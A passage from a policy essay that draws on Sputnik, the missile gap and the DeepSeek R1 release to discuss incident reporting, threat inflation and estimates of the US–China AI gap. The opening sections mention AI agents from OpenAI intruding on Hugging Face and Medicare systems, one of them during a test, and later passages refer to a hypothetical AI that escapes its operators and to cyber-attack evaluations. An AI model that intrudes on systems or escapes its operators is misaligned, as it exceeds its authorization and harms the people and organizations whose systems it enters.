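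However, his proposal covers publicly available models, and the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were internal. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting that includes internal models. The paper adds that the American government's center for testing advanced AI has a budget of only about $10 million a year, which makes a thorough investigation hard to staff. After an international incident, a rival may also reject the investigators' findings. When the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, a team with experts from five countries blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it, and China did not endorse the finding.

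**Prompt notice.** Ortega would require developers to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. In the Medicare case, the government would have been notified about four weeks sooner, but still almost eight weeks after the intrusion, because the deadline depends on when the company discovers what happened. A company that monitors its agents poorly would have less to report, so CNAS also wants companies to disclose how they monitor their systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a proposed American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports only for a short list of serious events, and only when they happened outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion began during a test.

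Companies object that early reports may be wrong or may reveal weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the first accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face described noticeably different attack paths. A developer could address these concerns by sending its first notice confidentially, labeling it preliminary, and correcting it later. Governments may also want confidentiality. The security chief at Services Australia, for example, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

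A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Norway's warning in 1995 never reached the Russian radar crews, and OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could give governments a dedicated place to send such notices. Each government would still have to decide who reads them at night, how quickly that person can reach its leaders, and how much to believe a rival's claim that an incident was an accident.

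## The Sputnik shock of 1957

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet news agency announced that the country had put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, so there was no doubt about who had launched it. Radio receivers around the world could pick up its signal. The launch hurt nobody, but it is still the standard example of a technological surprise, and surviving minutes, polls and budgets show how such an event can lead a government to speed up its own programs.

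Sputnik was a metal sphere 22 inches across that weighed 184 pounds, carried a radio transmitter and circled the earth about every hour and a half. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Most Americans had assumed their country's satellite would go up first, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter in a book on President Eisenhower.

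The rocket was more worrying than the satellite. People reasoned that if the Soviet Union could put an object into orbit, it could also drop a nuclear warhead on an American city. In August it had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and Premier Nikita Khrushchev now told *The New York Times* that "only technically ignorant people" could doubt it. He was right that the same type of rocket, the R-7, had flown in the test and launched the satellite. But Soviet engineers needed such a powerful rocket partly because they couldn't make their equipment small. Their warheads did not yet fit into the R-7's nose cone, and they could not aim the rocket reliably. According to NASA, the Soviet Union deployed only four R-7s as missiles and soon withdrew them, because they took too long to prepare and were easy to attack.

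On November 3, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog named Laika. The White House then invited reporters to watch a test of Vanguard, the American satellite rocket, on December 6. The rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in flames, according to Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik." The United States put its first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958, using an army rocket.

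### What officials already knew

Eisenhower was less surprised by Sputnik than the public was. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings he received from the CIA. In December 1955, its analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957, they thought it could do so that year. In April, they saw signs of a coming launch but couldn't tell whether it would be a missile or a satellite. As late as September 30, a CIA report left the impression that no launch was imminent.

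Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's own journal and wanted to show that the agency had not failed. The National Security Council's minutes (1957) partly support them. On October 10, CIA director Allen Dulles told the council that the launch had not come as a surprise. But Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said at the same meeting that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the United States had believed. In a 1958 review, the CIA also admitted that its analysts had said the Soviets *could* launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

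Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, had also warned officials in May 1955 that the prestige at stake "makes this a race that we cannot afford to lose." The administration nevertheless chose Vanguard over an army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard was separate from secret missile work, and its satellite would carry better scientific instruments. In September 1956, an army rocket reached an altitude of 682 miles, high enough to launch a satellite. Officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one in the nose cone.

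### How alarmed the public was

Launius writes that only "hysteria" begins to capture the American mood, and compares the effect of the launch with that of Pearl Harbor. The historian Robert Divine thought Eisenhower's restraint was wise but faulted him for failing to reassure the country. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the great majority of Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists created the crisis.

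The polls mostly support Mieczkowski. Claude Robinson surveyed Americans in the days after the launch and added data after Explorer 1 reached orbit. He found that 95 percent had heard of Sputnik, but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Four out of five either didn't think the United States was behind or expected it to catch up soon.

*American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) collects other polls, mostly without exact dates. In one by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. Gallup found that only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago considered Sputnik a blow to American prestige. In a Minnesota poll, 65 percent thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days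 of the Soviet success, but doing so took almost four months.

Some of this calm came from ignorance about satellites rather than a judgment that the danger was small. In Baltimore, only about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what an earth satellite was, and weeks of newspaper articles hardly changed that. Other figures suggest more concern. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but he also faced a weak economy and the crisis over school desegregation in Little Rock. Robinson concluded that the decline had come in the summer, before Sputnik. Worry may have grown after the first polls. Launius, quoted in Scientific American, thought people were concerned after Vanguard exploded, "and justifiably so."

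The social psychologist Donald Michael told the October 1958 seminar that if there had been any trauma, it had occurred in Washington. He thought leaders had mistaken the amount of news coverage for the strength of public feeling. In the terms of securitization theory, members of Congress were responding partly to an audience they had imagined. Their impression of the public was enough to produce new spending because they voted on the budgets themselves.

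### The people who made the launch a crisis

The furor took several days to build, according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, as commentators worked out what the launch meant for national security. Early on, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" and demanded an investigation "because the future of the United States may well be at stake." This was a securitizing move, in which Symington blamed Eisenhower's thrift as well as the Soviet Union.

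Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader and Symington's rival for the 1960 presidential nomination, arranged for his own subcommittee to investigate. According to NASA's *60 years ago*, its hearings began on November 25 and lasted six weeks, with 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. The first witness, the physicist Edward Teller, gave what Time's *Unpleasant Information* called a "dour estimate" of American strength. In January, Johnson told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth."

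Launius thinks Johnson was sincerely worried and also saw a political opportunity. Republicans had won the presidency in 1952 after blaming Democrats for communist gains in China and Korea, and Democrats could now make a similar accusation. Johnson's subcommittee also pressed for a larger military effort. In testimony reported in Papers Past's *Senator’s Evidence On U.S. Air “Initiative”*, he complained that the administration had proposed no increase and said, "We may have to initiate it here."

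People who built rockets had their own reasons to stress the danger. On the evening of the launch, von Braun told the incoming defense secretary, Neil McElroy, that the army could put up a satellite in 60 days if allowed. He was probably right that the army could have beaten the Soviets, but he was also asking for a job that the navy had won. The army, navy and air force were all developing missiles, and Mieczkowski adds that defense companies and scientists saw a chance to get more research money. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky." The *New York Post* complained of a nation "more adept at producing washing machines than sputniks," though it agreed with Eisenhower that the satellite could not hurt anyone.

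A secret report made the alarm worse. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither Committee to study a proposal for fallout shelters, but it ended up assessing the country's defenses as a whole. In November, the committee warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable. It recommended increasing the planned first generation of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year on defense for five years. The historian David Snead objects that the committee never assessed how likely the Soviet Union was to attack. In December, when the public was already frightened by Sputnik, *The Washington Post* published a summary of the report, which added to fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

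### What existed before and what changed

Most of the American response built on something that existed before the launch.

| Measure | Before the launch | After the launch | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and other defense | Missile spending had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957 | Eisenhower accepted a larger defense budget | About $2 billion more |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | The armed services ran rival projects | McElroy put all military space work under the new agency in February 1958 | About $520 million to start, partly for existing projects |
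| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | A civilian aviation agency founded in 1915 was already moving into space research | Congress expanded it into NASA, which opened on October 1, 1958 | Took over an annual budget of about $100 million |
| National Defense Education Act | The administration had already decided to promote math and science teaching | Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1958 | $1.6 billion over four years, as proposed |

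*Sputnik and the Race for Space* attributes the $2 billion to Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims of a missile gap together, and nobody can neatly divide it among them. The sum was substantial but equaled only about 4 percent of American military spending in 1960, and the missile programs were already growing quickly. In *The Genesis of Sputnik*, the historian Walter McDougall traces the rivalry to the German rockets of the Second World War, which he thinks pushed both sides into "premature fear and rivalry."

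The two new agencies had different origins. McElroy created ARPA partly to stop the armed services from competing with one another, as critics said they had done over missiles. Congress was also threatening to take over space policy, and one bill would have given all space programs to the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower initially wanted the Defense Department to run everything in space. He saw little point in flights to the moon because he didn't think the United States had an enemy there. *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015) explains that Eisenhower's science advisers persuaded him that military control would restrict research and make it harder to work with other countries.

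The education law is the clearest example of an existing plan that gained a new justification after Sputnik. Eisenhower's proposals to build classrooms had stalled in Congress over desegregation amendments. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that the administration had decided before Sputnik to emphasize math and science instead. After the launch, the administration could present the plan as a matter of national security. Congress replaced the proposed scholarships with low-interest loans, then passed the bill fairly easily.

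The US government did not need to break its normal rules to respond to Sputnik. Congress held hearings, amended bills and voted. Under a strict definition of extraordinary measures, Sputnik may not count as a case of successful securitization, yet the government still spent more and moved faster. A government could likewise speed up AI development through ordinary budgets, so the fifth step from an incident to an arms race is defined more strictly than it needs to be.

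There is also a hint of the sixth step, in which the rival responds. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2. If so, the American reaction to Sputnik 1 helped bring on the second shock.

### Why Eisenhower wanted to do less

Eisenhower had better information than his critics. Since 1956, American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. He learned from the pictures that the Soviets were still testing their ICBM, had made no preparations to deploy it and were at most a few months ahead. American bombers could still retaliate. He also didn't want to buy hundreds of liquid-fueled missiles. Crews had to fuel them just before launch, and solid-fueled missiles would soon make them obsolete.

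Eisenhower also had a broader objection to emergency spending, writing in a letter that a "garrison state" would weaken the way of life it was supposed to defend. When the Gaither Committee presented its findings, he asked whether it was proposing economic controls. He told his officials to avoid both panic and complacency.

Sputnik even helped Eisenhower with a legal problem. A satellite passes over other countries on every orbit, and in 1957 nobody had settled whether that violated their territory. According to a NASA chronology, an advisory panel had proposed in February 1955 that the United States launch a scientific satellite to establish the principle of "freedom of space." The air force was already working on a reconnaissance satellite that could replace the U-2, whose flights violated Soviet airspace. Eisenhower admitted that he would have considered similar Soviet flights over the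 United States an act of war. By October 10, Sputnik had flown over nearly every country without a protest, and Quarles told the National Security Council that the Soviets had "proved very helpful."

Eisenhower could not say most of this in public. Dulles suggested revealing that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower would not put the U-2 program at risk. At a news conference on October 9, he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota," but that he wished the country were further ahead in missiles. He also described satellites and missiles as "related only indirectly" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). That was true of the American programs, but the Soviet Union had launched its satellite on a missile.

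Eisenhower also underestimated the damage abroad. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance. It was reasonable to want to repair that damage even if the satellite was harmless. Eisenhower held the increase in defense spending below what the Gaither Committee asked for, but still spent more than he thought necessary.

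### How far the comparison with AI goes

Sputnik is the closest parallel for a rival unveiling a far stronger AI model, which is why commentators made the comparison when DeepSeek released a model in January 2025. In 1957, American officials had expected the satellite, much of the public was unconcerned, and the president played it down, but Congress and the administration still increased spending. The same could happen with an AI model. Secrecy could again make it harder to reassure the public, since a president who knew from spies that the rival's model was weaker than it looked might be unable to reveal the source.

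Sputnik is a much weaker guide to the blackout, or to an AI system that escapes its operators. Sputnik did what its builders wanted, so nobody needed to ask whether satellites were under control. The obvious complaint was that the United States did not have one. The closest thing to an accident in this history is the Vanguard explosion, an American failure in front of the press. It didn't lead to calls for fewer rockets. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, recommended giving any additional resources to the army's rocket rather than to Vanguard. A government that already feels behind might likewise treat an AI accident as a reason to back a different developer. But Vanguard failed to fly and hurt nobody, whereas an escaped AI might do harm because it was so capable.

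Government money might also have less effect on the pace of AI development than it had on rockets. In 1957, the US government paid for nearly all large rockets, so it could change the pace directly. Private companies now pay for most frontier AI development, though they might welcome government contracts.

Even where the Sputnik analogy fits, a shock can lead to arms control as well as more weapons. Teller considered Sputnik worse than Pearl Harbor and wanted many more nuclear weapons, while more moderate scientists wanted better research and education. Eisenhower chose Killian, one of the moderates, as an adviser. Wang argues that the president also used the shock to bring scientists who favored a nuclear test ban into arms control, where their work contributed to the limited test ban treaty of 1963. Military spending still rose. After an AI surprise, a president could similarly choose advisers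 who want to measure and control the technology as well as those who want to build it faster.

People remember Sputnik because its effects were large, so it can't show how often technological surprises have such effects. Calling something a "Sputnik moment" doesn't reproduce them. President Obama used the phrase in 2011 to ask for investment in clean energy and other research. Wang contrasts the divided politics of Obama's time with the broad agreement on the Cold War that had made spending possible under Eisenhower.

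The Soviet missile test of August 1957 caused far less commotion than Sputnik, although it involved the same type of rocket and had a more direct military meaning. The Soviet Union announced the test less than six weeks before Sputnik, but when a congressional subcommittee asked about it, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Sputnik was overhead, and anyone with a suitable receiver could listen to it. A rival's claim about a secret AI system might get a similarly muted response, while a model that anyone could try would be much harder to dismiss.

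## Overestimating what a rival can do

After Sputnik, many American officials and politicians warned of a missile gap, in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961, the Soviet Union had deployed about four. The missile gap is a standard example of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. But many people who believed in the gap were repeating the best estimate they had, so they weren't inflating the threat.

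Suppose analysts investigating the blackout think there is a 30 percent chance that China is running a secret crash program in AI. If the president tells Congress as a fact that China is running one, that is threat inflation, even if spies later find the program. If the analysts instead call the program nearly certain because a defector with a good record described it, and the defector made it up, they have made an honest error. If the president gives Congress the analysts' 30 percent estimate and asks for money to prepare, that is prudence, because a danger can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely.

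Whether a claim inflates a threat depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time, not on how things turned out. The speaker need not be lying, since people who have spent years studying a danger may sincerely see more of it than the evidence shows.

### The German bomb, the bomber gap and the missile gap

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leó Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany seemed interested. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had split the uranium atom the previous December. In 1942, James Conant, a leader of the American bomb project, thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead.

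That June, the German government decided against a full-scale bomb program. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had heard much the same from a British colleague, left the Manhattan Project. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whose account Belfield quotes, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why.

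The bomber gap came a decade later. From 1954 to 1957, American estimates put the Soviet fleet of long-range bombers in the hundreds. Belfield counts only 30 of the new M-4 jet bombers in 1956 and 93 built in total. The Soviet Union also had the Tu-95, so its whole fleet was larger, but still much smaller than the American fleet, which grew to more than 2,500 bombers. Many of those were medium-range B-47s, which the air force had begun buying before the scare.

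As evidence about the missile gap came in, American intelligence agencies lowered their forecasts of the Soviet missile force. These forecasts appear in declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which record the agencies' joint judgments.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could have about 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 two or three years later |
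| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, remembered the September 1961 estimate as "exactly four" Soviet missiles at a single site, against about 40 American ones. The estimate was less precise than that, but the Soviet Union did deploy four R-7s. Analysts became more confident largely because American satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory in August 1960.

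The first estimate may have been roughly right about how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, but many people then assumed that Khrushchev would build as many as he could. Ellsberg thought the real number meant that the Soviets had passed up their only chance to be able to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack, and that this made it hard to believe they were bent on world conquest as Hitler had been.

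### Why estimates run high

**Worst-case assumptions multiply.** An analyst may not know how many factories a rival has, how many missiles each one makes or what share of the missiles work. If the analyst doubles the best guess for all three, to be safe, the estimate of working missiles will be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the best guess. Each doubling looks modest, and a reader who sees only the final estimate can't tell how much caution went into it.

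Some institutions also benefit from alarm about a rival. In June 1961, air force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had more missiles than the joint estimate stated, while army and navy intelligence thought it had only a few. Each opinion suited the service that held it, because the air force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and the army and navy were competing for the same budget. The army and navy happened to be right, so a service's stake in an estimate is a reason to check it but doesn't show that it's wrong.

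Secrecy made checking harder. Belfield writes that officials sidelined the army's and navy's doubts and classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth of a missile gap persist. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and historians still disagree about how much he believed in it. When his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, the White House disowned the remark. Ellsberg later blamed his security clearances for his mistake, because he had trusted secret estimates too much.

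Publicly correcting an exaggeration can cause trouble too. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also treats a record-breaking Soviet nuclear test that month as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke.

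Analysts also have more to fear from missing a danger than from exaggerating one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had thought, and they did not want to repeat that failure. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991.

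A presidential commission later found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions about Iraq's weapons. But politicians claimed more than the analysts knew. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, while the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted even that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Honest error and threat inflation can therefore occur together, and one can make the other easier.

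Rivals sometimes encourage others to overestimate their strength. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and Saddam Hussein left some doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction, partly to deter Iran.

Finally, people tend to assume that a rival wants what they want, or would act as they would in its place. The United States renounced biological weapons, ended its program and destroyed its stocks. Yet according to Belfield, Soviet leaders cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention at least partly because they assumed the Americans would.

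### Dangers that governments missed

The same Soviet program shows how badly a government can underestimate a rival. Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they did not understand how large the program was until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The program had employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research, so an accurate description of it in 1980 would have sounded alarmist.

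American analysts also expected the Soviet atomic bomb too late. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29. The CIA repeated the same dates in a report of September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test. Some people had expected the Soviets to need a decade or more after the war. American analysts knew little about how much time spies inside the Manhattan Project had saved the Soviets.

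Secrecy made these cases hard to tell apart from the exaggerated ones. It hid the large Soviet biological program just as it hid how small the Soviet missile force was, so a lack of evidence could have meant either that there was nothing to find or that the Soviets were hiding something well.

### Racing against nobody

Belfield uses Szilárd and Ellsberg to argue that intelligent, well-meaning people can join a race against a rival who isn't racing. He worries that AI researchers will repeat their mistake. At RAND, Ellsberg and a colleague in their late twenties didn't join the pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of holding a terrible secret among people who work on the dangers of AI. He imagines them supporting an American project to build AGI because they believe China has at least a 10 percent chance of getting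 there first.

He draws three lessons: check that the rival is really racing, be suspicious of demands for secrecy, and remember that a crash program needs the support of experts, who can refuse it. To find out whether a rival has started a crash program in AI, he suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large purchases of computing power and unusual government spending.

Some of his claims about consequences are speculative. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the missile gap may have brought large missile forces forward by about five years. But American missile spending was growing quickly before Sputnik, which means much of the buildup had begun before the scare.

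In the comments on Belfield's essay, one reader accused him of hindsight bias, arguing that if there was a real chance of Hitler getting the bomb first, the Manhattan Project was a sensible response even though Hitler never tried. Belfield agreed that Szilárd was arguably right in 1939, but he put more weight on the programs continuing after better information arrived in 1944 and 1961. Another reader objected that he had chosen two cases that fit his argument and barely mentioned those that didn't. Belfield replied that he wanted to tell a cautionary tale, not to show that races are usually mistaken, and that he would like someone to count both kinds of error.

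His warning also fits government programs better than it fits today's AI industry. He defined a sprint as spending about 0.4 percent of the American economy each year, or $84 billion when he wrote. American technology companies have since committed more than $500 billion a year to AI, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. They would compete with each other even if China stopped.

### Avoiding both errors

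An analyst who becomes more willing to raise an alarm on the same evidence will miss fewer real programs but report more that don't exist. No rule removes this trade-off, but a government can keep its estimate of the danger separate from its decision about what to do.

Return to the 30 percent chance that China is running a crash program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring a real program would cost the United States 100 and that starting a crash program against nobody would cost 60. The expected cost of waiting is

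0.3 × 100 = 30,

and the expected cost of racing is

0.7 × 60 = 42.

So waiting is better. If the analysts raise their estimate to 50 percent to be cautious, the expected harm appears to be 50 from waiting and only 30 from racing. The decision changes even though nobody has learned anything new. The figure of 100 already reflects how bad it would be to miss a real program, so raising the probability counts the same caution twice. These sums also favor racing because they include no harm from racing against a real program.

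In this example, racing becomes the better choice once the probability that the program exists passes 37.5 percent. A government that could learn for certain whether it existed would avoid both mistakes, so the information would be worth up to 30, the expected loss from the best choice without it. In 1961, satellites similarly reduced the risk of both errors by supplying new evidence rather than changing how the government viewed the evidence it already had.

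A government can never be certain what its rival is doing, so it should also prefer measures that help whether or not the rival is racing, such as protecting power stations and AI companies from hackers. If it does start a crash program, it can write down beforehand what evidence would end it and have someone outside the program look for that evidence. Rotblat's colleagues had no such arrangement, and they had spent years building a bomb by the time they could have learned that Germany didn't have one.

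### How far behind China is

Estimates of the distance between Chinese and American AI range from almost nothing to more than a year, partly because people measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. On this index, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this second comparison is between closed and open-weight models rather than between countries.

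Even when people agree on the scores, their estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on how they count the months. Suppose the best American model scores 50 in January and 60 in May, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The gap is eight months if counted from the January model, which the Chinese model has beaten, or four if counted from the May model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results. If that line were straight, the American score would have reached 55 in March, making the gap six months.

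The choice of tests matters more. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on the center's own tests, some of which were secret (CAISI, 2026). The difference was small in mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a secret programming test they scored 44 and 78 percent. On CAISI's overall scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds were about 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high.

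A developer has commercial reasons to choose tests that flatter its model, much as Khrushchev had political reasons to boast about missiles. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it again found the model less capable than its developer had claimed.

A small gap in test scores can hide a large difference in ability when the leading models score near the top of the test. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report of October 5 that put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Caixin Global (2026) gives a similar gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Yet only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may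 fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A politician could cite the Business Times article to argue that China is close behind, or Ahmed's to argue that it is slipping.

Cyber ability is the measure most relevant to the blackout. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to 10 through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, but was almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two American models made in April. Epoch AI's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind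 on cyber*, by Barry, covers the newer GLM-5.3 and puts the gap at six to seven months.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. From computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but tests show a gap of about six and a half months. The article attributes much of the difference to distillation. If that's right, Chinese companies stay close partly by learning from American models, and a faster American program could speed up China's progress too.

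Comparing adoption leads to a different answer again. The Cipher Brief article argues that China may be ahead in the race that matters, putting AI to use across the economy. It points out that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. But 80,000 Hours reports that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance has monthly users. Robot installations and downloads are also weak evidence of who will first build an AI system that could overcome nuclear deterrents, which was Aschenbrenner's concern.

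The right measure depends on the threat. A government worried about hackers should look at cyber tests, and one worried about a crash program should look at chips, spending and what researchers are doing. The tests above cover only models that outsiders can use, so they could miss a secret program in either country.

The 80,000 Hours article also observes that people who talk about the gap often have their own interests to promote. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind," and wants permission to sell it more chips. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts," but he too pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. The article's author wants AI development to slow down, and the article takes its figures from other sources.

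### Correcting an estimate after an incident

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its success in tests of designing websites and other software that users see. Five days after that, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's success at designing websites was a poor guide to its performance in these cyber tests.

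That correction took a week because the testers could use the model. After the blackout, they might have only traces of what the model did. The intelligence agencies would probably classify those traces, so outside experts who thought the officials were exaggerating would have nothing to examine. An analyst who had said in the spring that China was seven months behind would be under pressure to explain the blackout, even if the estimate was still correct, and few people want to tell a president that a rival is weaker than it looks while several million voters have no electricity.

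The blackout would also be a poor measure of Chinese AI, though people would be tempted to treat it as one. The GTG-1002 hackers, for instance, used Anthropic's model, so their success demonstrated an American capability. An attacker also may not need the best model. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that China has overtaken the United States, and thinks a blackout like this one would have a 30 percent chance of happening if it had and 20 percent if it hadn't. The revised probability is

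(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14.

The blackout should raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that China is ahead from 10 percent to 14, which is little reason to start a crash program. The numbers are invented, but the size of the increase depends on how much more likely the blackout would be if China were ahead, not on how frightening it was. Regular public tests would help, because a government would find it harder to quietly revise an estimate it had published before the blackout.

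## The DeepSeek release of January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed as well as the best American model on sale in several difficult tests. A week later, American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in a day, and people were comparing the release to Sputnik. Like the satellite, R1 hurt nobody, and it was clear who had made it. The case therefore shows how the current American government reacts to a technological surprise when it already knows who was responsible.

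### What R1 could do

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. It gave the model math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training software adjusted it toward the answers that scored above the group's average. An early version trained only in this way improved from solving 15.6 percent of the problems in an American high-school math competition to 77.9 percent.

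The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 for o1. But o1 did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7 percent to 71.5) and much better on short factual questions (47.0 to 30.1). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested their models under different conditions.

R1 was also unusually open. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that anyone could download the weights and build on them, although DeepSeek did not release the training data. DeepSeek also offered a free app, which by January 27 was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. The public could therefore confirm for itself that R1 existed, as it could with Sputnik by listening to the satellite's radio signal.

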